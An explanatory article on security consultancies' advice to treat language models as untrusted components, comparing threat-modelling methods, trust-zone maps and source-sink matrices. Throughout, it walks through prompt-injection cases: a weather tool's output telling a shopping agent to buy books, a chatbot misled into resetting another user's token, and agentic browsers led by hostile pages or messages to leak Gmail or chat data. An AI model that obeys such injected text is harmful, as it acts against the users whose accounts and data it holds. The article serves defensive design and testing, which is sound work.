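# Treating the language model as an untrusted component in security consultancies' guidance

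## What does it mean to treat a language model as untrusted?

Treating a language model as untrusted means assuming that an attacker can control its output, and putting the security controls in the ordinary software around it. A large language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies build these models into software that answers customers, searches documents, writes code and places orders, and some hire security consultancies to test or review that software for weaknesses. Several consultancies also publish advice on building AI applications, and in much of it they advise developers to treat the model as untrusted.

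Treating a model as untrusted goes against habit, because developers generally trust the components they put into an application themselves. That trust makes sense for code, whose behaviour they can work out in advance. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article from the British consultancy NCC Group, argues that a model should not get the same trust, because nobody can measure beforehand how it will respond to every kind of input. The reasons lie in how an application supplies the model's input and what it does with the output.

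### How text becomes an action

The context window is all the text a model receives for one response. For each request, the application assembles it from the developer's instructions, the user's message, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has retrieved and any results from other programs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that descriptions of the available functions also go into the system message, with the developer's instructions, and count as input tokens. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, explains that although the exchange feels like a conversation, the context is one growing document to which the application and the model take turns adding text.

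A model cannot send an email on its own, so developers give it tools for actions like this. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the procedure. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary code, usually the developer's own, runs the operation with those arguments and sends the output back to the model. The model then either answers the user or makes another tool call. An agent is a system that repeats this loop, with the model choosing each call, until it completes a task.

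In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model produces a call to a tool named get_weather, with San Francisco and Celsius as the arguments. The developer's code runs the tool and returns "15 degrees" to the model in a message whose role is "user", inside a block that marks it as a tool result. Any other text from the weather service would have reached the model the same way.

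Nothing in this loop establishes who or what prompted a tool call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls fit the schema, the formal description of a tool's arguments, but a call that fits the schema can still trigger an action the user never wanted. Some text also reaches the model before the developer's code can inspect it. For web search and page fetching, Anthropic's servers run the tool and feed the output to the model, and the application usually sees that output only afterwards.

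### One stream of tokens

Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database executes part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. He points out that a database separates commands from data, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark a passage as data, and model makers can train models to give such passages less weight, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate data from instructions.

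The usual markings are role tags, which label each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how closely a model's internal representation of a text's role matches its tag. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained classifiers to detect the tag from the model's internal activations. Because only the tag varied, the classifiers could learn only its effect. They then ran the classifiers on text whose style and tag disagreed. In one model, text written in the style of a user scored 99.7% as user text under the correct tag, and still scored 87.6% when tagged as tool output.

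Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it measured lowest to 70% where it measured highest. Measuring the confusion requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems, so the method cannot establish how every current model behaves. Model makers have nonetheless acknowledged that the problem remains. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who in October 2025 called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

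### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, modelling it on SQL injection. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

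People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post distinguishing them. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. An earlier version of OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of weaknesses in AI applications, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for prompt injection carried out directly by a user. The two do overlap. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve this goal or quite different ones, such as phishing or leaking confidential data.

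For a security tester, the important difference between a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection is who is harmed. In a typical jailbreak, the user wants forbidden content and gets it, which harms the developer's reputation or anyone who suffers from how the user uses the answer. A user who carries out a direct prompt injection may want something else, such as records or functions that their account does not allow. This harms the organisation that runs the application and the people whose records it holds.

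Indirect prompt injection lets a third party give the model instructions through content it processes. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which introduced the idea, observed that earlier work had assumed the user prompts the model, and examined what follows if that is wrong. An attacker can leave text in a web page, a product review or an email without accessing the application directly. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's software then passes to a model for scoring. The recruiter gets a corrupted result despite using the software normally. If the model has tools, the harm extends to whatever those tools can do with the victim's account.

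NCC Group prefers the name "cross-user prompt injection" because the attack resembles cross-site scripting, a web attack in which one person's code runs in another person's browser session. Browsers are meant to run code, but this becomes dangerous when a stranger supplies the code. The firm regards a model's ability to follow instructions in the same way.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers had terms for this problem long before language models. They divide a system into trust zones, parts whose contents they trust to the same degree, and call the line where data passes between zones a trust boundary. In an online shop, a trust boundary separates the customer's browser from the payment code, which has to check whatever the browser sends because any customer could have altered it. Engineers also follow the rule of least privilege, giving each program or user only the permissions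 that the job requires. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes this rule from the computer scientist Jerome Saltzer.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from a story that Hardy describes as nearly true in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

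Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and could not keep them apart. The remedy was to make each request carry its own authority, so that debugging output would go only where the user had a right to write. David C thinks a language model is the same sort of deputy but has no such remedy, and calls it "inherently confusable". A programmer could change the compiler to declare which authority it was using, but a model takes in the developer's words, the user's and a stranger's as one stream, and its tool calls carry no reliable record of which words produced them.

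### The central claim

The consultancies base their advice on the claim that anyone who can put text into a model's context window may be able to control the model's output, so software must handle that output as it would handle input from that person.

When a model's context window contains text from several people, its output should be trusted only as much as the least trusted of them. NCC Group gives the example of a model that receives a fixed instruction from the developer, a question from the user and some public product reviews. Its output should be trusted no more than text written by a reviewer, which for security purposes means not at all. Similarly, a model that has read a public forum should have no more power over a user's account than the forum's members have. If the model summarises a malicious review and the summary stays in the conversation or goes to a second model, everything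 produced from it is also what NCC Group calls "polluted". In a companion article on design patterns, NCC Group concludes that there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and also trust its output.

Calling a language model "untrusted" is a statement about how much authority it should have. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) recommends treating language models as potential threat actors, or attackers. David Brauchler of NCC Group argues that developers cannot rely on a probabilistic system to moderate itself, and should build on the understanding that it may carry out malicious actions. This precaution makes sense even if the model has no bad intentions and is rarely wrong, just as a web shop checks every submitted form although nearly all its customers are honest.

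Good average behaviour is a weak defence when an attacker chooses the input. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain command hidden in a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against most models, and in 26% in the worst case. A better disguised version of the same command succeeded in 56 to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. David C therefore measures the possible damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

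NCC Group compares the model to an overenthusiastic, overconfident intern who does useful work but whom an outsider can talk into almost anything. Better training makes that less likely, but the firm says the only sure protection is to keep the intern away from resources such as the company's payment system.

The claim is conditional, which limits what developers have to do. If the context window contains only the developer's instructions and the user's own request, the output is as trustworthy as the user, and the model can reasonably do what the user is allowed to do. The claim also does not cover every way of attacking a model. Brauchler also describes attackers who tamper with training data, which can alter a model's behaviour before any application assembles a context window.

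### A question about the weather

Brauchler's talk at the Black Hat security conference, *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, illustrates the claim with an example labelled "A Disaster Application" in the slides. A shopping assistant has four tools that let it buy a product, delete an account, add a friend and get the weather. When a user asks for today's weather, the model calls the weather tool, and the outside service returns a short forecast followed by an instruction to buy its author's book in bulk.

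The slides end with the reply, and the purchase is the implied next step. The reply is now in the context window with the user's question and the description of the purchasing tool. If the model then calls that tool, the call will look like any other, and the application's code will place the order in the user's name.

The component that failed was the application around the model. It accepted a purchase order from a model that had just processed text from an outside source, and treated the order as the user's own. The weather service did send hostile text, but it lies outside the application's trust boundary, where developers should expect such text. The model followed the instructions in that text, as language models are known to do sometimes.

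Hardy describes a similar fault in the case of the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler gained an extra permission. Each of the shop's tools may also be sound by itself. The mistake was letting the model use the purchasing tool while it read outside text, without checking the result. Removing that tool before the forecast arrived, or asking the user to confirm the order, would have stopped the purchase.

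## Which firms give this advice, and how do their versions differ?

Consultancies have published this advice since at least May 2023, when the Swiss firm Kudelski Security told developers to assume they could not fully prevent prompt injection and to limit the damage through design. NCC Group gave the most detailed version in articles from 2024 and 2025, and other firms have published shorter ones. All of them tell developers to limit what the model can reach, but they disagree about some other controls and about how much protection to expect.

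### Refrain, Restrict, Trap

In spring 2023, developers were starting to connect language models to other software through ChatGPT plugins and OpenAI's programming interface, and people kept announcing fixes for prompt injection. Hamiel (2023), a research director at Kudelski, dismissed them all in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*. One popular fix, recommended in Andrew Ng's course on prompting, was to put triple backticks or other delimiters around the user's text. Hamiel likened this to begging the application not to do something, since delimiters do not separate instructions from data.

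Hamiel proposed three steps instead. The first, Refrain, is to leave the model out wherever ordinary code would do. Developers should ask what harm a failure or manipulation would cause and what the model adds that other methods cannot. If they go ahead, they should break the feature into steps and use the model only for those that need it, leaving tasks such as reformatting data to ordinary code. Leaving the model out of the application entirely is the only measure Hamiel guarantees.

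"Restrict" means limiting what a manipulated model could affect. If the model has company-wide permissions rather than one person's, it might delete everyone's email instead of just that person's. Hamiel therefore recommends limiting permissions, isolating applications from each other, and requiring a person's approval before any potentially devastating command. Hamiel also advises developers to reduce untrusted data, which can come from log files and other applications as well as the web, and to avoid agents that act without human intervention.

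In the last step, Trap, ordinary code applies rules to the model's input and output, such as limiting length or removing certain text. Hamiel has the least confidence in this step. Developers have long tried to solve security problems by filtering, but filtering is even harder with a probabilistic system, and strict filters annoy users.

Later guidance has mostly kept the second and third steps. NCC Group also keeps part of Refrain in what it calls minimal delegation, under which a model might write out a formula but would pass it to a conventional solver.

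### NCC Group's articles and a false date

In February 2024 Brauchler published a threat-modelling method that treats the model as a potential attacker. In the same article, Brauchler suggested splitting the work between two models, one that takes the user's requests and can act on them, and another that reads outside text and has no access to state-changing or confidential functions. By October 2024 Brauchler was calling this the "gatekeeper" approach, in *AI and cyber security*. Two longer articles followed, one on design principles and one on architectures.

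The second article, Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, is dated 1 January 2020 on its web page. That date must be wrong, because the article discusses prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, and refers back to the article on design principles. NCC Group's *Annual Cyber Security Research Report 2025* dates both articles to 10 March 2025.

### WithSecure's canvas

WithSecure, a Finnish security company, summarised its defences in a one-page diagram in 2024. The diagram shows the controls for each stage of a request's path through the application.

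- **Input:** Check it against the context, block well-known attacks, and use a classifier or a similarity search to find hostile prompts. An allow-list can confine the application to approved kinds of request.
- **Separation:** Mark outside content with border strings or special tokens, so that the model is less likely to take it for instructions.
- **Output:** Treat it as untrusted, and filter or sandbox anything dangerous before a browser or another program receives it.
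- **Tools:** Apply least privilege, check permissions again downstream, and limit the operations and parameters each interface accepts. The interfaces also need protection against ordinary attacks such as SQL injection.

The canvas also explains why training cannot close every gap. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 100,000 tokens has 50,000 to the power of 100,000 possible texts, a number with about 470,000 digits. Developers train models on human feedback to behave well, but WithSecure notes that this covers only common, expected prompts, and attackers can search the rest.

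### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, from July 2025, discusses how many hours a client should buy for a security test. The firm's answer depends on what the model can access, since testers should assume that a user can read or do anything the model can. In its example, a developer instructs a support chatbot to reset an access token only for the token's owner, but another user gets the token reset by misstating who made the request.

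Include Security calls a model a "two-way trust boundary" because a user can reach protected functions through it and hostile output can come back. The firm concludes by recommending that the model have no more data or power than its user, that any action be confirmed outside the model first, and that both input and output be treated as untrusted. Where possible, it prefers a chatbot that explains how to make a change instead of making it. A model with little access needs fewer hours of testing, so clients who follow the advice may buy less of the firm's time.

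In August 2025 the consultancy Reversec published working code for the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Bishop Fox's undated post, *You’re Pen Testing AI Wrong*, is probably from about the same time, since it advertises a webcast that AppSec Adventures' *Breaking AI* (2025) listed that July. Most of the post is about how to test models through conversation. Its section on defence recommends a sandbox, separation from sensitive data and functions, live monitoring, and human approval for any action that affects users, permissions or critical workflows.

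Trail of Bits draws its advice from work on a named product. In April 2025 it tested Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, for Perplexity, the company that makes it. The testers showed that when a user asked for a summary of a hostile web page, the assistant could send that user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, ends with five recommendations:

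1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Give system prompts, user input and external content separate levels of trust, each with its own validation rules.
3. Test the system regularly with a library of prompt injection techniques.
4. Apply least privilege, and audit what the agent can actually reach.
5. Validate, sanitise and monitor the AI's input like any other user input.

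Least privilege, or something very close to it, appears in all these publications, while the other controls vary more. It is the main theme of SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), in which one speaker complains that people stop caring about it once AI is involved.

| Source | Human approval | A second model as a check | Filtering or sanitising |
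|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiel, 2023 | Before potentially devastating commands | Not discussed | Yes, but hard to get right |
| Brauchler, 2025 | To verify suggested purchases | Never to validate output | Convert text to a safe data type |
| WithSecure, 2024 | Not listed | A classifier for hostile prompts | On input and output |
| Include Security, 2025 | Before any action | Not discussed | Encode output for the browser |
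| Bishop Fox, about 2025 | For elevated access and critical decisions | Yes, as one layer | Not enough alone |
| Trail of Bits, 2026 | Not among the five recommendations | Not listed | Yes, on input |

### What the firms distrust

The firms apply the word "untrusted" to different things. Trail of Bits applies it to external content, and Include Security applies it to everything that enters or leaves the model. Bishop Fox treats the model itself as untrusted by default. NCC Group sets the level of trust by the least trusted source, so that level changes from one request to the next.

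The difference matters when an assistant has read only its own customer's message. NCC Group would let the assistant call a function that changes that customer's account if the function checks the customer's session and the customer confirms the change. Bishop Fox would not let any model trigger a sensitive operation directly, whatever it had read, and would send the request through separate code for validation or approval. In practice, both designs put ordinary code between the model and the account.

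NCC Group's version allows more useful applications, but it depends on developers knowing where every piece of text came from. If they overlook one source, a model with privileged functions may read text written by an attacker. A blanket rule like Bishop Fox's requires less tracking but is somewhat less convenient.

### Whether one model can check another

Brauchler writes that "LLMs should never be used to validate the output of LLMs", because the checking model can be manipulated too. Bishop Fox recommends using secondary AI systems to review or validate a model's output before the application acts on it.

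The two firms are closer than these sentences suggest. Brauchler's prohibition comes in a passage about passing data from an untrusted model to a trusted one, where a failed check would let an attacker's text through. Brauchler's 2024 article was milder about watchdog models, which monitor other models' inputs and outputs. It accepted them as an extra layer but rejected them as a primary defence, because they raise many false alarms and a determined attacker can get past them. Bishop Fox lists the second model last, after measures that include isolation and human approval.

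How much a second model's approval should count remains in dispute. The second model has to read the suspect output, so text that manipulated the first model may manipulate it too. If it can only block actions that ordinary code has already permitted, an attacker who fools it can do no more than if it weren't there. But if its approval is what permits an action, fooling both models is enough to get the action through. Bishop Fox's advice is compatible with either arrangement, though only the first is consistent with treating models as untrusted. Neither firm gives figures for how often a reviewing model catches an attack.

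### Whether text can be sanitised

Sanitising means removing or neutralising the dangerous parts of an input. Trail of Bits and WithSecure list it as a control. Hamiel was doubtful about it in 2023, because prompt injection uses natural language and does not depend on special characters. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Brauchler finds few ways to pass free text safely from a less trusted zone to a more trusted one, but does not explicitly rule out sanitisation.

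Whether a web browser or a language model will read the text explains much of this disagreement. A browser follows a fixed grammar, so code can encode the characters that would begin a script, and the browser will display them harmlessly. WithSecure's output encoding and Include Security's advice about browsers both rely on this. A language model has no such grammar, so any ordinary sentence may work as an instruction.

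When another model will read the output, Brauchler proposes replacing the text altogether. If the application needs a suggested quantity from a product description, the untrusted model can supply a number, and ordinary code can check that it is a whole number. An attacker might still make the number wrong, but cannot put an instruction in it. Brauchler's diagram of this exchange labels the results "sanitized variables", so NCC Group also uses the word "sanitized", but for a much stricter operation than filtering prose.

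Trail of Bits recommends sanitisation alongside least privilege and several layers of defence, but does not specify which kind of sanitisation it means. Its advice does not depend on a filter catching everything, and a developer who adopted only the filter would have little protection.

### How much the firms promise

Hamiel promises the least. The three steps are meant to reduce losses of money, privacy and sensitive data, and Hamiel says they do not address misinformation or stop a model from saying things its developer never intended. Include Security likewise offers developers a way to reduce the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach.

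NCC Group's claims grew stronger over time. In February 2024 Brauchler wrote that separating the models "does not universally solve the data-code problem". By March 2025, in an article on architectures, Brauchler wrote that such designs could mitigate entire classes of vulnerability if developers implemented them properly. The abstract of Brauchler's Black Hat talk, which NCC Group posted that September, promised patterns and validation strategies that "completely mitigate natural language injection attacks".

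Part of the growth is in the wording. The abstract begins by calling the elimination of prompt injection a lost cause, so "completely mitigate" must refer to the consequences. Attackers may still manipulate the model that reads their text, but that model has no privileges worth exploiting. In the shopping example from the March article, a malicious review can then cause nothing worse than an incorrect summary.

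Even on this reading, "completely" is too strong, because an incorrect summary can still persuade a customer to buy a bad product. The March article also acknowledges that its gatekeeper design has a single point of failure, the model that takes the user's requests and holds the privileged functions. If an attacker's text reaches that model, the application is about as exposed as one that uses a single model for everything. The modest 2024 statement therefore describes the published designs more accurately than the conference abstract does.

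### Official guidance

In a December 2025 article from the UK, David C agrees with the consultancies on the main point, advising designers to focus more on deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that constrains what the system can do) than on keeping malicious text away from the model. The article recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls while an attacker is still refining an attack. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, which is close to Hamiel's first step, and also warns against any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

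This agreement does not show that the consultancies persuaded the National Cyber Security Centre. David C cites academic and industry research on secure designs, including the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The article's simplest rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. NCC Group had published nearly the same rule in March 2025, but David C credits it to a conversation on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

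On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, the document covers risks from the behaviour of agents as well as threats and vulnerabilities. Most of the consultancies' advice is narrower in scope.

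The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, reports that the agencies want organisations to have security controls in place from the outset and to introduce agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), they also advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies emphasise the choice of task more than most of the consultancies do. A consultancy often first sees an application after the client has decided to build it, whereas the agencies also address organisations that have not yet decided.

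The 2025 edition of OWASP's list has separate entries for prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. The last two correspond to faults the consultancies describe. Include Security warns about output that reaches a browser or a command line unchecked, and NCC Group uses "excessive agency" for a model whose functions have more privileges than its user. OWASP added a list for agents in December 2025. According to Okta, which sells identity software, more than 100 industry experts contributed to it, and its first two entries are agent goal hijack and tool misuse.

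Companies that build AI applications may be slower to change. *RSAC 2026* (Underhill, 2026), an account of an interview with Brauchler from April 2026, reports that many organisations still concentrate on guardrails and overlook more serious weaknesses.

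## How do firms map trust boundaries and data flows around a model?

Firms list the text that reaches a model and the systems its output can reach, then look for routes that could carry an attacker's text from one to the other. This is part of a threat model, a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how. NCC Group and Trail of Bits have published methods for mapping these routes, and Include Security has published a short set of questions that helps with part of the mapping.

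### Include Security's questions

Include Security starts with the model's purpose, since that largely determines what the model can access. For a support chatbot, the firm asks which requests the bot can help with, and whether it only passes on documentation or can also call functions that change something, such as a password reset. For a tool that writes or revises text, the firm asks what user data the tool can read, whether any of it is confidential, and whether the tool merges it with other users' data. It also asks where the finished text goes and whether a browser will display it.

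The firm tells testers to assume that a user can reach whatever the model can, so it considers "what can the model access?" the most important question. In its token-reset example, the chatbot's support documents add little to the attack surface because they are already public, while the one function for resetting tokens adds much more.

A firm can ask a client these questions before testing starts, when it has to estimate the hours. However, the questions mostly cover attacks by the user. None directly covers who else can write text that the model reads, so a reviewer who relied on them alone could miss indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim.

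### Replacing the model with an attacker

NCC Group calls its method Models-As-Threat-Actors, or MATA. The reviewer draws the application, replaces every model in the drawing with an attacker, and works out what that attacker could reach. Brauchler introduced the method in 2024 with a simple reference architecture of four parts:

- a backend server that holds protected data
- a backend API, the interface through which other programs request that data
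- a frontend API, which receives users' requests and can call the backend API
- a language model, which receives users' text from the frontend API and can also call the backend API.

A user's request can therefore reach the data by two routes, one of which passes through the model. If the developers put the permission checks in the frontend API, then once the reviewer replaces the model with an attacker, that attacker can bypass the checks by calling the backend API directly. So Brauchler tells developers to treat any backend function the model can call as if it were public, with its own checks on who is calling and what they may do.

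Brauchler then describes four attacks on this architecture. In "privileged access via language model", the attacker wants to read or change data that the frontend would withhold. His example is a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several users' data at once. A reviewer has to check whether the model has access to more than its user does.

"Response poisoning in persistent world" is an attack on other users. Brauchler uses "persistent world" for an application that does not isolate one user's queries from material others can influence. The model may keep training on what users submit, or its prompts may include text an attacker can edit. If a model summarises forum threads, for instance, anyone who posts in a thread can affect the summary other people get. The reviewer therefore needs to know whose text enters each user's context window.

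An attacker who poisons the training data changes the model itself. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and enough malicious messages led it to send ordinary users malicious replies. A reviewer should check who can write to the training data, including through rating buttons and poorly secured storage.

"Model asset compromise" covers whatever the model already has, including secrets in its prompt or training data, the functions it can call, its own structure and the computing power it runs on. Substituting an attacker for the model makes it obvious that putting a password in the prompt, a common mistake, gives the password to the attacker.

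Brauchler concludes that every asset the model can access in this architecture is vulnerable to known attacks. This is a useful worst case, but it treats a model that reads only developer instructions the same as one that reads a public forum. Brauchler's 2025 Black Hat slides refine the approach so that the reviewer replaces a model with an attacker only when that model receives untrusted data.

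The reviewer needs the client's help to draw all this. The 2024 article advises clients to give testers the architecture documents, the initial prompts, the expected data formats and a list of the systems on either side of the model. It also suggests interviewing the system's architects about some attacks that would be slow and expensive to carry out.

### How trust passes from input to output

A reviewer has to know how far to trust each model before deciding which ones to replace. In a conventional application, trust is fairly stable, and a user keeps the same level for a whole session. NCC Group trusts a model only as much as the least trusted source in its context window, so a model's level can change with every request.

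This amounts to taking a minimum. Suppose a reviewer gives the developer's instructions a trust score of 3, the user's message 2 and public product reviews 0. The output of a model that reads all three gets the lowest score:

min(3, 2, 0) = 0

If a second model reads this output together with a new message from the user, its own output scores min(0, 2) = 0. Adding trusted text never raises the score, so the output of every later model that reads the result also scores 0, and the rule increasingly restricts agents on long tasks.

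A single scale of trust does not capture every restriction, because two customers may be equally trusted and still have no right to change each other's accounts. NCC Group deals with this by limiting a model to functions that its least trusted input "would be entrusted to execute". When the input comes from several authors, the safe functions are those that every author may use. If a customer may edit their own account and read a forum, and a stranger may only read the forum, a model that has read text from both should only be able to read the forum.

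Developers can break this rule in two ways. If the stranger's post can change the customer's settings, security engineers call it horizontal privilege escalation, because one user gains another's powers. If an ordinary customer's message can trigger an administrator's function, they call it vertical escalation. NCC Group describes these as the two most common kinds of privilege escalation that AI agents introduce.

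### The source and sink matrix

Brauchler's slides show the data flows around a model as a table of sources and sinks. A source is a system that produces input for a model, and a sink is anything that uses the model's output. The reviewer lists the sources across the top and the sinks down the side, and writes in each cell what an attacker could achieve by getting text from that source to that sink.

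| Sink | The user's own profile | Descriptions of accounts | Vector database of documents | The user's context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shown to users | N/A | Conversation poisoning | Conversation poisoning | N/A |
| Markdown in the interface | N/A | Conversation exfiltration | Conversation exfiltration | N/A |
| Writer of internal configuration | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | N/A | Excessive agency |

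The slides do not describe the application or explain the cells marked N/A, but most of the pattern makes sense if the profile and context window hold the current user's own text, while account descriptions and the document database include text from other people. A vector database stores documents so that software can retrieve passages by similarity of meaning.

The top row covers the answers users see. Text in an account description or a retrieved document could change what the model tells someone else, so the cells for both are marked "conversation poisoning". The other two cells are probably empty because a user who plants text in their own profile or messages affects only their own answers.

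Markdown, the sink in the middle row, is a notation for formatting text that can include images. To display an image, the user's software requests it from a web address, and that address can carry data to whoever runs the server. In his 2024 article, Brauchler cites an attack on Google's Bard chatbot in which a malicious document caused the chat history to leak this way. This is why the row lists "conversation exfiltration" under the two sources that other people can write to. A user who attacked this sink through their own text would only leak a conversation they could already read.

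The bottom row covers a function that writes the application's internal configuration, which ordinary users presumably have no right to change. The user is now a possible attacker too, so the profile and context window, harmless in the first two rows, are marked "excessive agency" along with the account descriptions. A grid is more useful here than a list of risky inputs because the danger of a source depends on where its text can end up.

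The N/A in the document database's cell for the configuration writer is harder to explain, because the upper rows show that the database can carry hostile text. Perhaps the application never offers the configuration writer to a model that has read retrieved documents, or perhaps only staff who are already allowed to change the configuration can add documents. Reviewers who make their own matrix would benefit from recording the reason for every N/A, so that nobody mistakes an unchecked route for a safe one.

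A filled cell gives testers a specific attack to try and developers a specific connection to cut. In *Your AI is not as secure as you think it is*, a podcast interview with Brauchler, South describes these "source-sink chains" as key vulnerability points and says organisations need to move from securing components to securing data flows.

In *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Schneider (2026) recounts how researchers showed in 2025 that an email the user never opened could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak other emails through an image address. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft has since mitigated it. Schneider points out that the email intake, document retrieval, model access and tool connections each had suitable controls. A matrix with a column for incoming email and a row for displayed images would have put this route in a single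 cell, although someone would still have had to fill it in correctly.

*MATRA* (2026) presents a threat-modelling framework that rates attacks by likelihood and damage, which the matrix does not do. Reviewers first assess the impact on each asset, then estimate the likelihood with attack trees, diagrams that break an attack into the steps it requires. The paper uses the agent OpenClaw as its case study.

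### Four trust zones in a browser

An exfiltration cell in the matrix names the attacker's way in and way out, but leaves out how the private data got into the context window. Trail of Bits includes that step in its model of agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides such a browser into four trust zones:

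- **Chat context:** the conversation history, the agent's loop and its local state.
- **Third-party servers:** mainly the model itself, when another company runs it.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user interacts with, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- **External network:** the wider internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes of violation.

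| Class | Where the data goes | Examples of tools |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | Fetching a web page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN | From browsing origins into the chat context, and on to any third-party model | Retrieving personal data from an online service |
| REV_CTX_IN | From the chat context into browsing origins | Logging the user in, adding to the browsing history |
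| CTX_OUT | From the chat context to the external network | Making any web request |

INJECTION alone lets an attacker mislead the user. In one demonstration, a planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. With CTX_OUT as well, the testers could send parts of the conversation to an outside server. When they added CTX_IN, the agent collected private data from a website where the user was logged in and sent that out too.

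Combinations do more harm because each class supplies something the others lack. INJECTION gives the attacker control, CTX_IN brings in data worth stealing, and CTX_OUT sends it out. Reading the user's email and opening web pages are both normal tasks for an agent. Schneider recommends checking for the same combination, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

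That check does not cover REV_CTX_IN, which can cause harm without sending any data out. Trail of Bits got an agent to silently log the user into an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information. An attacker could also fill someone's browsing history with illegal content.

All seven attacks in the article involve INJECTION, which supports Trail of Bits' view that the agent's inability to separate data from instructions is central. The firm does not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same products.

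The firm calls its trust-zone model simplified, and one of its own attacks shows where it needs more detail. The testers sent a user a hostile direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked the agent for a summary, it leaked contact names or snippets of other messages. The message arrived through a site where the user was logged in, so it was in the same zone as the private messages it was used to steal. A reviewer would have to divide the zone further for any site that displays other people's content.

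### Two zones for Comet

In its 2025 audit of Perplexity's Comet browser, Trail of Bits divided the system into two primary trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and the servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then traced how data moved between the two zones through the tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history.

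This boundary separates computers by who runs them, and it shows when private data leaves the user's machine. It does not separate websites from each other, so it misses the route of the Gmail attacks described earlier, which began on one site and took data from another. The four-zone model shows that route because it gives each website its own zone and includes the attacker's servers. Browsers' same-origin policy keeps websites from reading each other's data, and the firm uses the four-zone model as the basis for its proposal to extend that policy to AI agents.

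Trail of Bits says the Comet map helped its testers develop attacks systematically. It does not compare them with testers who worked without a map, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Firms also need to redraw a general map for each product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven agentic browsers and found that how their agents can interact with web content varies widely, so one browser may block a route that another leaves open.

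### What the maps miss

All these methods depend on the reviewer listing every source, including those that do not look like input, such as Schneider's example of tool descriptions. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which each server describes its tools and the model reads the descriptions to choose between them. A reviewer may draw such a tool only as something the model calls, and overlook that its publisher can write text into the context window through the description. The publisher can also change the description after the customer has approved it, so the map may later become wrong. Schneider advises developers to pin the approved version.

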